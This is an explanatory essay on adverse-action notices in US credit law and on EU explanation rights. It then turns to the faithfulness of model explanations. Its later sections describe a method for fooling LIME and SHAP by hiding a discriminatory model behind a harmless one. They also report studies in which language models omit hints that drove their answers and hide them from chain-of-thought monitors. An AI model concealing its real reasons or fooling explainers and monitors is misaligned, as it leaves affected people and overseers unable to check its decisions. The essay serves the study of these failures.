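When an American lender refuses a loan because of a score, the applicant, unlike Loomis, has a right to be told which factors counted most against her. This right comes from two federal statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 to entitle rejected applicants to specific reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when the lender used a credit report and lets the applicant dispute the report's contents.

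### Who gets reasons, and how specific they must be

ECOA requires a lender to give reasons for any "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, canceling an account, worsening its terms or declining to lend roughly the amount requested. The lender may send its reasons straight away or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the statute, the lender cannot say only that she missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. The CFPB's official interpretation adds that the lender may not leave out a principal reason, although the agency thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The same duties apply when a loan officer decides without a score.

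If the lender relied on a credit report, FCRA also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used, with the key factors behind that score. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. Listing these factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain only the score, and the lender may have refused the loan for another reason, such as low income.

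Neither statute makes the lender reconsider the loan once the agency has corrected the report, so the applicant has to apply again. The dispute procedure covers only the data, so she cannot use it to argue that the lender's model gives too much weight to an accurate entry.

Borrowers who are charged more for a loan have weaker rights than applicants who are refused one. A 2003 Senate report, cited in a Federal Reserve and FTC notice, called the notice that lenders send under the FCRA the "primary tool" for discovering mistakes in credit reports. The senators worried that lenders generally did not have to send one if they charged more instead of refusing credit. Congress responded by requiring a separate notice for borrowers whose reports led to materially worse terms. It discloses the score and its key factors, but not the lender's own reasons for the price.

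### Which federal rules are still in force?

The CFPB explained how these duties apply to complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders not to use a model so complex that they could not give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them not to pick the closest item on a sample form when that was not the real reason. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

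The law did not change when the agency withdrew its circulars. The statute has no exception for complex models, and the official interpretation still requires accurate reasons. Applicants can therefore make the circulars' argument without citing them, and guidance from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the circulars in court. But applicants have lost a plain official statement that a lender's choice of model does not excuse a vague notice.

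The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, ended liability under Regulation B for disparate impact. A policy has a disparate impact if it applies the same rules to everyone but disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough business reason. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special lending programs for disadvantaged groups. It did not change the notice requirements, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, so a lender that uses machine learning must give the same reasons as before.

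### From a scorecard to a list of reasons

Lenders designed this system around scorecards, which give points for each factor and add them up. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain how developers set the points in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. The developer divides each factor into ranges and compares how common each range is among past borrowers who defaulted and those who repaid. Suppose 30 percent of those who defaulted, but only 10 percent of those who repaid, used more than 80 percent of their credit limits. The likelihood ratio for that range is 3, and the logarithm of this ratio is the range's "weight of evidence". A regression then multiplies each weight by a coefficient that accounts for overlap between the factors, and the developer rescales the results into points.

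To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender's software compares the applicant's points on each factor with a benchmark and lists the largest shortfalls as "reason codes". The official interpretation accepts two benchmarks. One is the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other is the average among all applicants. This invented applicant scored 160 points, and the pass mark is 195:

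| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Points lost | Average of all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limits used | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Late payments | 30 | 45 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Age of oldest account | 25 | 35 | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Recent applications for credit | 35 | 38 | 3 | 40 | 5 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 37 | −13 | 45 | −5 |
| Total | 160 | 200 | 40 | 245 | 85 |

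If the lender gives two reasons, the first benchmark produces "share of credit limits used" and "late payments". The second produces "age of oldest account" and "share of credit limits used". Both lists are lawful, but the second starts with a factor that only time can change.

Neither list shows her how much she needs to improve. If she paid down her cards and gained 25 points, she would have 185 and the lender would refuse her again. To pass, she would also need to regain most of the points she lost for late payments. The lender does not have to disclose the points, the pass mark or the benchmark it used.

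A scorecard is well suited to giving applicants reasons they can use, because the points for each factor do not depend on the rest of the record. If a lender knows that an applicant's card balances lowered her score by 25 points, it also knows that fixing them would raise it by the same amount.

### Models in which factors interact

Many newer credit models use gradient-boosted trees, which combine large numbers of small decision trees. In these models, the effect of one factor can depend on another. High card balances might matter a lot for someone with a short credit history and hardly at all for someone with a long one. There is then more than one answer to how many points a factor took off the score.

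Shanklin and colleagues give an example. A short history and high use of credit limits together raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent applications add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. The lender could divide the joint effect equally, as a common method based on Shapley values does, or it could ask how much the log odds would fall if only one factor changed:

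| Factor | Joint effect divided equally | Fall if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit limits | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The middle column adds up to the actual total of 9.5, while the last adds up to 13.5 because it counts the joint effect twice. A lender that used the equal division and gave two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. If the record of high credit use was a mistake, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it, although correcting it would help her more than changing either factor listed.

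Changing one factor at a time isn't always better. Suppose a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the regulation does not settle which method a lender should use. In their example, a lender could avoid the problem by giving a short credit history and high use of credit limits together as a single reason.

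The choice of benchmark also affects which reason comes first. Sudjianto and Burakov trained a model on simulated credit records and compared each declined applicant with two sets of applicants who had narrowly passed: a broad sample, and those the model treated as most similar to the declined applicant. Switching from the broad sample to the similar applicants changed the leading reason for 32 percent of declined applicants, while replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7 percent.

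In the most extreme case found, the applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of her credit limit. The delinquency was the main reason for her score when she was compared with the broad sample, but her credit use was the main reason when she was compared with similar applicants, who also had late payments but used less of their credit. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet its age also counted against her in the comparison with the broad sample, because the simulation made long histories riskier for people who use much of their credit. A real notice that listed "age of oldest account" for such a person would look like a mistake even if it was accurate.

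Both comparison groups consisted of applicants just above the pass mark, so a lender could defend either under the official interpretation. This gives the lender considerable freedom to choose which reason to put first. An examiner should at least ask the lender to set the comparison group in advance and record it. The 32 percent figure comes from one simulation with deliberately strong interactions, so it is not an estimate for real lenders.

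### Accuracy in practice

In January 2025, CFPB examiners reported that some lenders with complex scoring models had not adequately tested how they selected the reasons in their notices, and told them to do so. That July, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender it had accused of sending notices with inaccurate reasons and failing to test its models for discriminatory effects. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the accusations.

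These cases don't show how common inaccurate notices are. An applicant can rarely discover that the reasons she was given are wrong, since she sees neither the model nor anyone else's results, so complaints would miss most errors. There is also little direct evidence on what applicants do with accurate reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation and Shanklin and colleagues' analysis both concern how lenders choose reasons, not whether people who receive those reasons later get credit.

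### Errors, improvement and discrimination

An applicant might want reasons so that she can correct an error, improve her next application or prove discrimination, and each purpose requires different information.

To correct an error, the applicant needs to know what the lender's records contain. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) serves this purpose best, because it gives her the credit report itself. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, about one in five consumers had a mistake that a credit agency corrected after they disputed it, and about one in 20 had a mistake that might have made them pay more for credit. The agency also has to investigate disputes properly. In January 2025, Equifax agreed to pay $15 million after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that it had mishandled disputes, including by ignoring documents that consumers sent.

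The ECOA notice is less useful here because it names a factor without giving the recorded value. An applicant who has paid one bill late might not be surprised to read "late payments", but she would notice the error if the notice listed "four late payments since March". Adding the value would reveal nothing about the model, and it would also help applicants catch errors in information that did not come from a credit agency, such as an income figure the lender mistyped.

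To improve her next application, the applicant needs to know which changes would be enough. The notice lists the factors but not how much, or even in which direction, she should change them. She can usually guess that lower balances are better, but not whether closing an unused card would help. The notice can also go out of date if the lender replaces its model before she applies again.

Discrimination is the hardest claim to prove from a notice. Shanklin and colleagues cite legislative history showing that Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. This deterrent would work only if someone could catch a false explanation. The notice helps an individual applicant mainly by committing the lender to a reason. If the lender gives her short time at her address as the reason, and she finds that it approved people of another race with even shorter residence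 and otherwise similar records, a court may infer that the stated reason was a pretext.

An accurate notice can't reveal disparate impact, because detecting it requires data on many applicants. A disparate-impact claim also now requires a different legal basis. The CFPB argues that ECOA's text has no language about effects, and that the old regulation relied only on legislative history. In that history, the Senate report explicitly said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA. It accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage applicants may still be able to bring them.

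Courts may still overturn the change. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued on October 29. It was the second challenge to the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Some states have their own disparate-impact rules, but these face challenges from lenders. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes their argument that New Jersey's rule pushes them toward race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids.

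### When is a score itself a decision?

European law starts from data protection law rather than credit law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A company may use such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. US credit law gives applicants no equivalent right to reopen a refusal.

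The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected credit agencies' long-standing argument that they only supply a number and the bank decides in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only general information and withheld the weights as a trade secret.

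The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would have no duty to explain a decision it had not made. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* notes that the Article 22 duties therefore fall on the agency and not only on the lender.

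The weak point is the phrase "draws strongly". A bank could have an employee look briefly at each application and then argue that a person made the decision. The applicant would have to show that the employee almost always follows the score, but only the bank has those records. It would make more sense to require the bank to disclose how often its employees override the score.

### What explanation is enough?

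In the next case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK's credit score was good. This gave her reason to suspect a mistake, but she could not find one from what the company had told her.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the CJEU held that an explanation must let a person understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not follow either. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with no late payments, your score would have passed".

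The ruling favors people who want to understand a decision over experts who want to test it. An applicant cannot do much with thousands of decision trees, but an expert could run her data through them to check whether the simple explanation is true. If she receives only the explanation, she has to trust the company that wrote it. It would be best to give the applicant a short explanation and give a regulator or court access to the model.

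The CJEU partly provides this by requiring an authority or a judge to review disputed trade secrets. It also ruled that a country may not decide the outcome in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) concludes that laws need revision if they let secrecy automatically block access. Private review is better than a flat refusal, but the applicant can't answer material she hasn't seen, and an authority without technical staff may not notice that an explanation misdescribes the model.

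### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It applies when a lender's decision seriously affects someone and is based on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most AI used for credit scoring. It applies even if a human made the final decision. The person affected may ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

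Under the Act's timetable, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026, but applicants may not be able to use it then. The European Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would postpone the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. It would leave the date of Article 86 unchanged but delay the section that defines which systems are high-risk. A lender could argue that nobody can use the right under Article 86 until that section applies. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring by name.

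The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from November 20, 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay. These rights apply even if the process is only partly automated. The directive is more useful to an applicant contesting a refusal than Article 86 of the AI Act, which provides an explanation but no review.

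| Law | Correcting an error | Improving an application | Proving discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA | Names the factor, not the recorded value | Names the factor, not the change needed | Commits the lender to a reason that may prove false |
| FCRA | Gives access to the report and a right to dispute it | Gives key factors for the credit score only | Gives little help |
| GDPR | Shows which data the company used and lets the person correct them | May show what would have changed the result | Gives no data on other applicants |
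| AI Act, Article 86 | May reveal a mistake in the main elements | Depends on how detailed the explanation is | Gives no data on other applicants |

### Gaming, cost and secrecy

Lenders worry that applicants who know the reasons will game the score. An applicant might pay off her cards just before the agency records the balance, then borrow the money again. This can happen, but she can't learn from the notice how many points she would gain. Many of the obvious ways to raise a score, such as paying bills on time, also make her a better borrower. Gaming is a greater problem for factors that only correlate with repayment, such as the age of a car, but applicants have good grounds to object to those factors anyway.

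The CFPB cited compliance burdens when it withdrew its guidance, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. But software that calculates a score can also list reasons for almost nothing, and ECOA already lets lenders that handle no more than 150 applications a year give theirs orally. Lenders have a stronger argument if they would have to give up a more accurate model because they cannot explain its results. Some people who would have repaid their loans may then be refused credit. A lender that makes this argument should show how much accuracy it would lose with a model that limits interactions, since the loss may be small.

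The need for secrecy is the weakest objection to the American notice, which discloses no weights or formula. This objection is stronger against the European duty to explain how a company used someone's data. But the credit agency SCHUFA undermined it even there in 2025, when it announced a new score based on 12 criteria, with points that consumers would be able to add up themselves.

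## Do explanations of a model's output show how it was reached?

A simple points score like SCHUFA's new one needs no separate explanation. More complex models have no list of points to add up, so companies rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the output, but an unfaithful one can still sound sensible.

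An opponent can test an explanation only if it makes a claim that could turn out to be false. The three common kinds make different claims:

| Kind | Example | What an opponent needs to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Your card balances took 25 points off your score" | The method, its settings, the comparison data and a way to repeat the calculation |
| Counterfactual | "With $8,000 more income, you would have passed" | A way to run the changed record through the same version of the model |
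| Written reason | "I rejected this candidate because the profile shows no degree" | A prediction that follows from the reason, such as a different result if the profile showed a degree, and a way to rerun the model |

### Shapley values

Feature attributions divide a model's output among its inputs. The best-known way to do this comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in the 1950s how to share a team's winnings among its members. For a model, the "members" are the features. The calculation starts from a baseline record, switches the features one at a time to the person's actual values, and notes how much each switch changes the output. Because the order can matter, a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

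φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*. *n* is the total number of features, and |*S*| is the number in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the person's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the *n* features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

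Take a model with two features, *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, and a person with the values (1, 1). The output is 1. This table shows how much each switch adds, starting from two different baselines:

| Order | *x*₁, from (0, 0) | *x*₂, from (0, 0) | *x*₁, from (0, 1) | *x*₂, from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *x*₂ first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |

With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. With (0, 1), *x*₁ gets all of it, because the baseline's *x*₂ already matches the person's, so switching it changes nothing.

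Suppose that *x*₁ = 1 means a missed payment, *x*₂ = 1 means an address in a certain district, and an output of 1 means a refusal. The model refuses only people who have missed a payment and live in the district. If the lender compares a rejected applicant with someone who has neither feature, the explanation attributes half of the refusal to her address. If the lender compares her with a neighbor in the district who has paid on time, it attributes none of the refusal to her address. Both results are correct answers to different questions. A lender that wanted to hide the role of the district would choose the comparison with the neighbor.

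SHAP, a popular program based on Shapley values, usually averages over a set of background records instead of using a single baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output for the background records. An opponent can check that sum, but it will be correct whichever background records the company chose.

### Choosing among explanations

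*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, argues that a complicated model has no single true account of how much each feature contributed, so every explanation method has to make assumptions. Many sets of assumptions are reasonable. A company that explains its own decision can therefore pick a reasonable set that suits its interests, without falsifying anything, and an examiner will have no grounds for calling the result wrong. Developers debugging their own model do not face this problem, because they have no reason to mislead themselves.

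The paper's experiments show how much explanations of the same prediction can differ. In one, the researchers trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then explained one prediction in four ways. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to age, while a method called DiCE attributed the most to capital gains.

The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a set of diabetes records, two models made the same prediction for 94 percent of patients, but SHAP could explain that prediction differently for each model. On breast cancer data, the researchers trained one model properly, to 96 percent accuracy, and another on random labels. SHAP's explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so a plausible-looking chart of attributions is not even good evidence that a model has learned anything.

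A regulator could remove some of this freedom by fixing the method and the comparison data in advance. The company would still choose the model, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could show that one accurate model was less appropriate than another. They conclude that an examiner who can run records through the model should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly.

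That is good advice for someone looking for discrimination across thousands of decisions, but it goes too far for a single applicant, who may not know which of 20 features to test first. An explanation gives her a feature to start with and commits the company to a claim that a test might refute.

### Deceiving LIME and SHAP

A company willing to cheat can do much more. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided entirely by race or sex but whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless.

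LIME explains a prediction by making many altered copies of a person's record and running them through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the features to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP also runs altered records through the model. In both cases, many of these records look unlike those of any real person, and a second program can learn to recognize them. Slack and colleagues used this to build a model with two parts:

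*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if the record looks real, and ψ(*x*) otherwise

Here *f* is the discriminatory rule and ψ is a harmless one. The model applies *f* to real people, while LIME and SHAP mostly receive outputs from ψ. On ProPublica's COMPAS data, *f* labeled every African American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. After the attack, LIME ranked an irrelevant made-up feature as most important for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84 percent of them. The models built to fool LIME matched *f*'s decisions on every real record, and those built to fool SHAP matched them on 91 percent of COMPAS records.

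A simple comparison of the model's decisions about real defendants would expose the trick, because race determined nearly all of those decisions. An examiner who can read the code might also notice the second part. The attack is dangerous mainly when the company has to disclose only the explanation.

### Honest disagreement

Explanations also conflict when nobody is trying to deceive. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing the loan.

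The researchers then compared six methods on several datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data, which has 20 features to COMPAS's seven, but LIME and one version of SHAP agreed closely on images.

Two explanation methods may disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement alone does not show that both are unreliable. One might measure how sensitive the score is to a small change in income, and another how far the person's income moved the score from the average. More worryingly, when Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86 percent of the answers either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said that the person did not know how to choose. An opponent should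 therefore ask which other methods the company tried and what results they gave.

### Newer attacks and repairs

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes another way to manipulate attributions. A vendor that wants its model to use a protected feature such as race without an auditor noticing can make the feature look less important by encoding it differently, for example by regrouping its categories. Sorting a continuous feature into different bands can have a similar effect. Changing the encoding is harder to condemn than hiding a second model, because every developer has to encode the data somehow. An auditor who sees only the encoded data cannot tell what the attributions would have been under another encoding.

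*The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes attacks that use many small random shuffles to change how fair a model appears and undermine SHAP explanations. The attacker can spread the shuffles over a long period to avoid detection. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack by Slack and colleagues. But even if a particular attack is blocked, someone still has to choose the baseline, and in the example of the missed payment and the district, that choice was enough to hide the role of the address.

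### True counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 to help people understand, contest and alter decisions without seeing inside the model. They are easier to test than attributions, because running the model on the changed record shows whether the output changes as claimed.

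Many explanations of the same decision can be true at once. Suppose a lender requires an income of $40,000 from people in one zip code and $30,000 from everyone else, and it refuses an applicant from that zip code who earns $32,000. She would have passed with $8,000 more income, or with an address in any other zip code. The lender can truthfully give her the first explanation and never mention the second.

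With real models, there are far more counterfactuals to choose from. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each applicant. Some methods look for the smallest change, but someone has to decide whether $8,000 of income is a smaller change than two more years in the same job.

A counterfactual also describes only the model it was computed for. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision and was about as accurate. On the breast cancer data, changing a single feature was often enough to change one model's result, but never enough for another model with a similarly low error rate.

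The applicant in the zip code example can use her counterfactual to contest a wrong fact. If she already earns $42,000, she can tell from the letter that the lender has the wrong figure. She can also contest the letter itself if her income later rises to $40,000, nothing else changes, and the lender still refuses her using the same model. She cannot use the counterfactual to contest the rule, because the letter doesn't show that people elsewhere need $10,000 less. It also doesn't show whether she could realistically raise her income without changing anything else that affects her score. If she took a better-paid job, for example, her short time in it might lower her score.

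Most of these problems arise because the lender chooses the change. If the applicant or a regulator could submit a few changes of their own, they could find out what would have happened at another address. The lender would reveal only those results, not its formula.

### Planting a hint

Language models give reasons for their answers in ordinary sentences. Many also write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. This passage may not be an accurate record of how the model reached the answer, because the model generates it word by word like any other text, and the answer may depend on things the passage leaves out.

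To test whether an explanation shows how a model reached its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice. The second time, they add a hint that points to a different option from the model's first answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning includes the hint as a reason for choosing B.

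*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether models acknowledge hints that influence their answers, using six kinds of hint. In that study, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a reviewer should not treat a long, careful-looking explanation as a sign of faithfulness.

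Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Of 35,856 questions with hints, 10,276 led a model to switch to the hinted answer. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. The kind of hint made a large difference:

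| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert favors this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question include an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledge least often are also the most likely to occur in an institution. When a model reviews a benefits claim, the file may well contain an earlier decision or a caseworker's opinion.

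A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning passages but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but final answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short and may leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a claimant who receives only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. Several newer commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, which creates the same problem.

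### What a faithfulness rate depends on

These percentages vary between studies and scoring methods. Young measured 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and suggests that the difference may be due to more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Scoring the same text differently also changes the result. The overall rate was 69.7 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the cases, and 82.6 percent with a combination of keyword rules and three other models. For the hints about an expert's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9 and 97.3 percent, respectively.

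Young (2026) concludes in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that faithfulness, as researchers now report it, is not an objective property of a model. A company that advertises a faithfulness rate should therefore have to disclose the hints and scoring rules it used, along with some of the raw answers.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) raise the more basic objection that a short passage of text cannot report everything that happens inside a large model, so leaving out a hint may make the reasoning incomplete without making it false. In some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful passages passed other tests of faithfulness. When the researchers allowed more computation, the share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90 percent in some settings.

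This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it does little to help someone contesting an output. If a caseworker's opinion changed the result and the explanation leaves it out, the claimant cannot respond to that opinion, even if every sentence in the explanation is true.

The LessWrong post *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports results for newer models given either simple hints, which give the answer away, or complex hints, which take some computation to use. With simple hints, every model sometimes followed the hint while concealing it. The rate was 3 percentage points above the no-hint baseline for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 points above for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, no model's rate was more than 5 points above the baseline. The likely explanation is that a model can only do a long calculation by writing it out, so the text reveals the calculation.

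That is encouraging for people who watch for elaborate misbehavior. It helps less with detecting discrimination, because an applicant's name can affect a model's output without any written steps.

### Can a stated reason predict the next decision?

Hint tests look for omissions in an explanation, whereas *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reading the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. It should help if it reports the basis for the model's decision.

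They gave 18 models short profiles, for example of a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Other models then had to predict the first model's answer for a similar profile that differed in one or two features. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

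gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictors are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanation was also more useful than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model beyond what any outsider could guess.

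But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. One came from GPT-5.2, in a traffic dilemma where a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

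An opponent can use this method without any special knowledge of the model. She assumes the stated reason is true, works out what it implies for a slightly different case, and runs that case through the model. For example, if the stated reason for rejecting a female candidate is lack of experience, the model should also reject a man with the same record.

When a model says it rejected an option because something was missing, the obvious test is to add the missing information and run the model again. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open-weight models to choose among several short profiles of people or films and say what was missing from one they had rejected. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. A reader can catch that kind of error without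 rerunning the model by checking the complaint against a copy of what the model read.

For other complaints, Rastogi added the missing fact to the profile and asked again, then repeated the test with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one run with three models, the model chose the profile with the missing fact but not with the irrelevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the reverse. The difference was not statistically significant with other models, or when there were six profiles to choose from instead of four. With six profiles, the irrelevant sentence also helped the rejected profile more than it helped one the model had not mentioned. Adding text to a profile can therefore change the result even when the text is irrelevant, so an opponent who uses this test should also try an irrelevant addition.

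Some researchers are trying to train models to give explanations that better reflect how they reached their outputs. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that explanations that don't reflect the real decision become a "fabricated paper trail". Its method rewards a model for mentioning the factors that influenced it and leaving out those that did not. Ordinary training on examples was not enough, because models that had correctly identified the influential factors still struggled to include them in their explanations.

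Another difficulty may remain even after training. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and different explanations when run twice on the same input. An explanation requested afterwards may therefore come from a different run than the one that decided the case. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's predictions less accurate.

### What does "90 percent sure" mean?

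A language model will also produce a confidence figure if someone asks for one. Unlike the likelihood ratios from DNA software, this figure does not come from a stated calculation. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model picks up the language of confidence from human writing without learning how often confident people are correct. The figure may still be useful, but only if someone has checked it against actual outcomes.

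ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, checked 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, running each model three times. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability that the answer is right and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly says "25 percent" each time scores 0.1875.

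Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on how well the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and always says "70 percent" is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.21, which is worse than the honest guesser. Scoring above 0.1875 does not by itself prove that a model is badly calibrated. Scoring above 0.25 does, because no perfectly calibrated set of forecasts can score higher than that. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was therefore clearly wrong, and the study found that it was especially overconfident on questions about spatial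 reasoning and the exact wording of books.

One test question asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, and another asked for the color of a kiosk in Madrid. Good results on such questions may not carry over to legal or financial ones. The test also used only one prompt, and earlier work the paper cites found that prompt wording substantially affects calibration.

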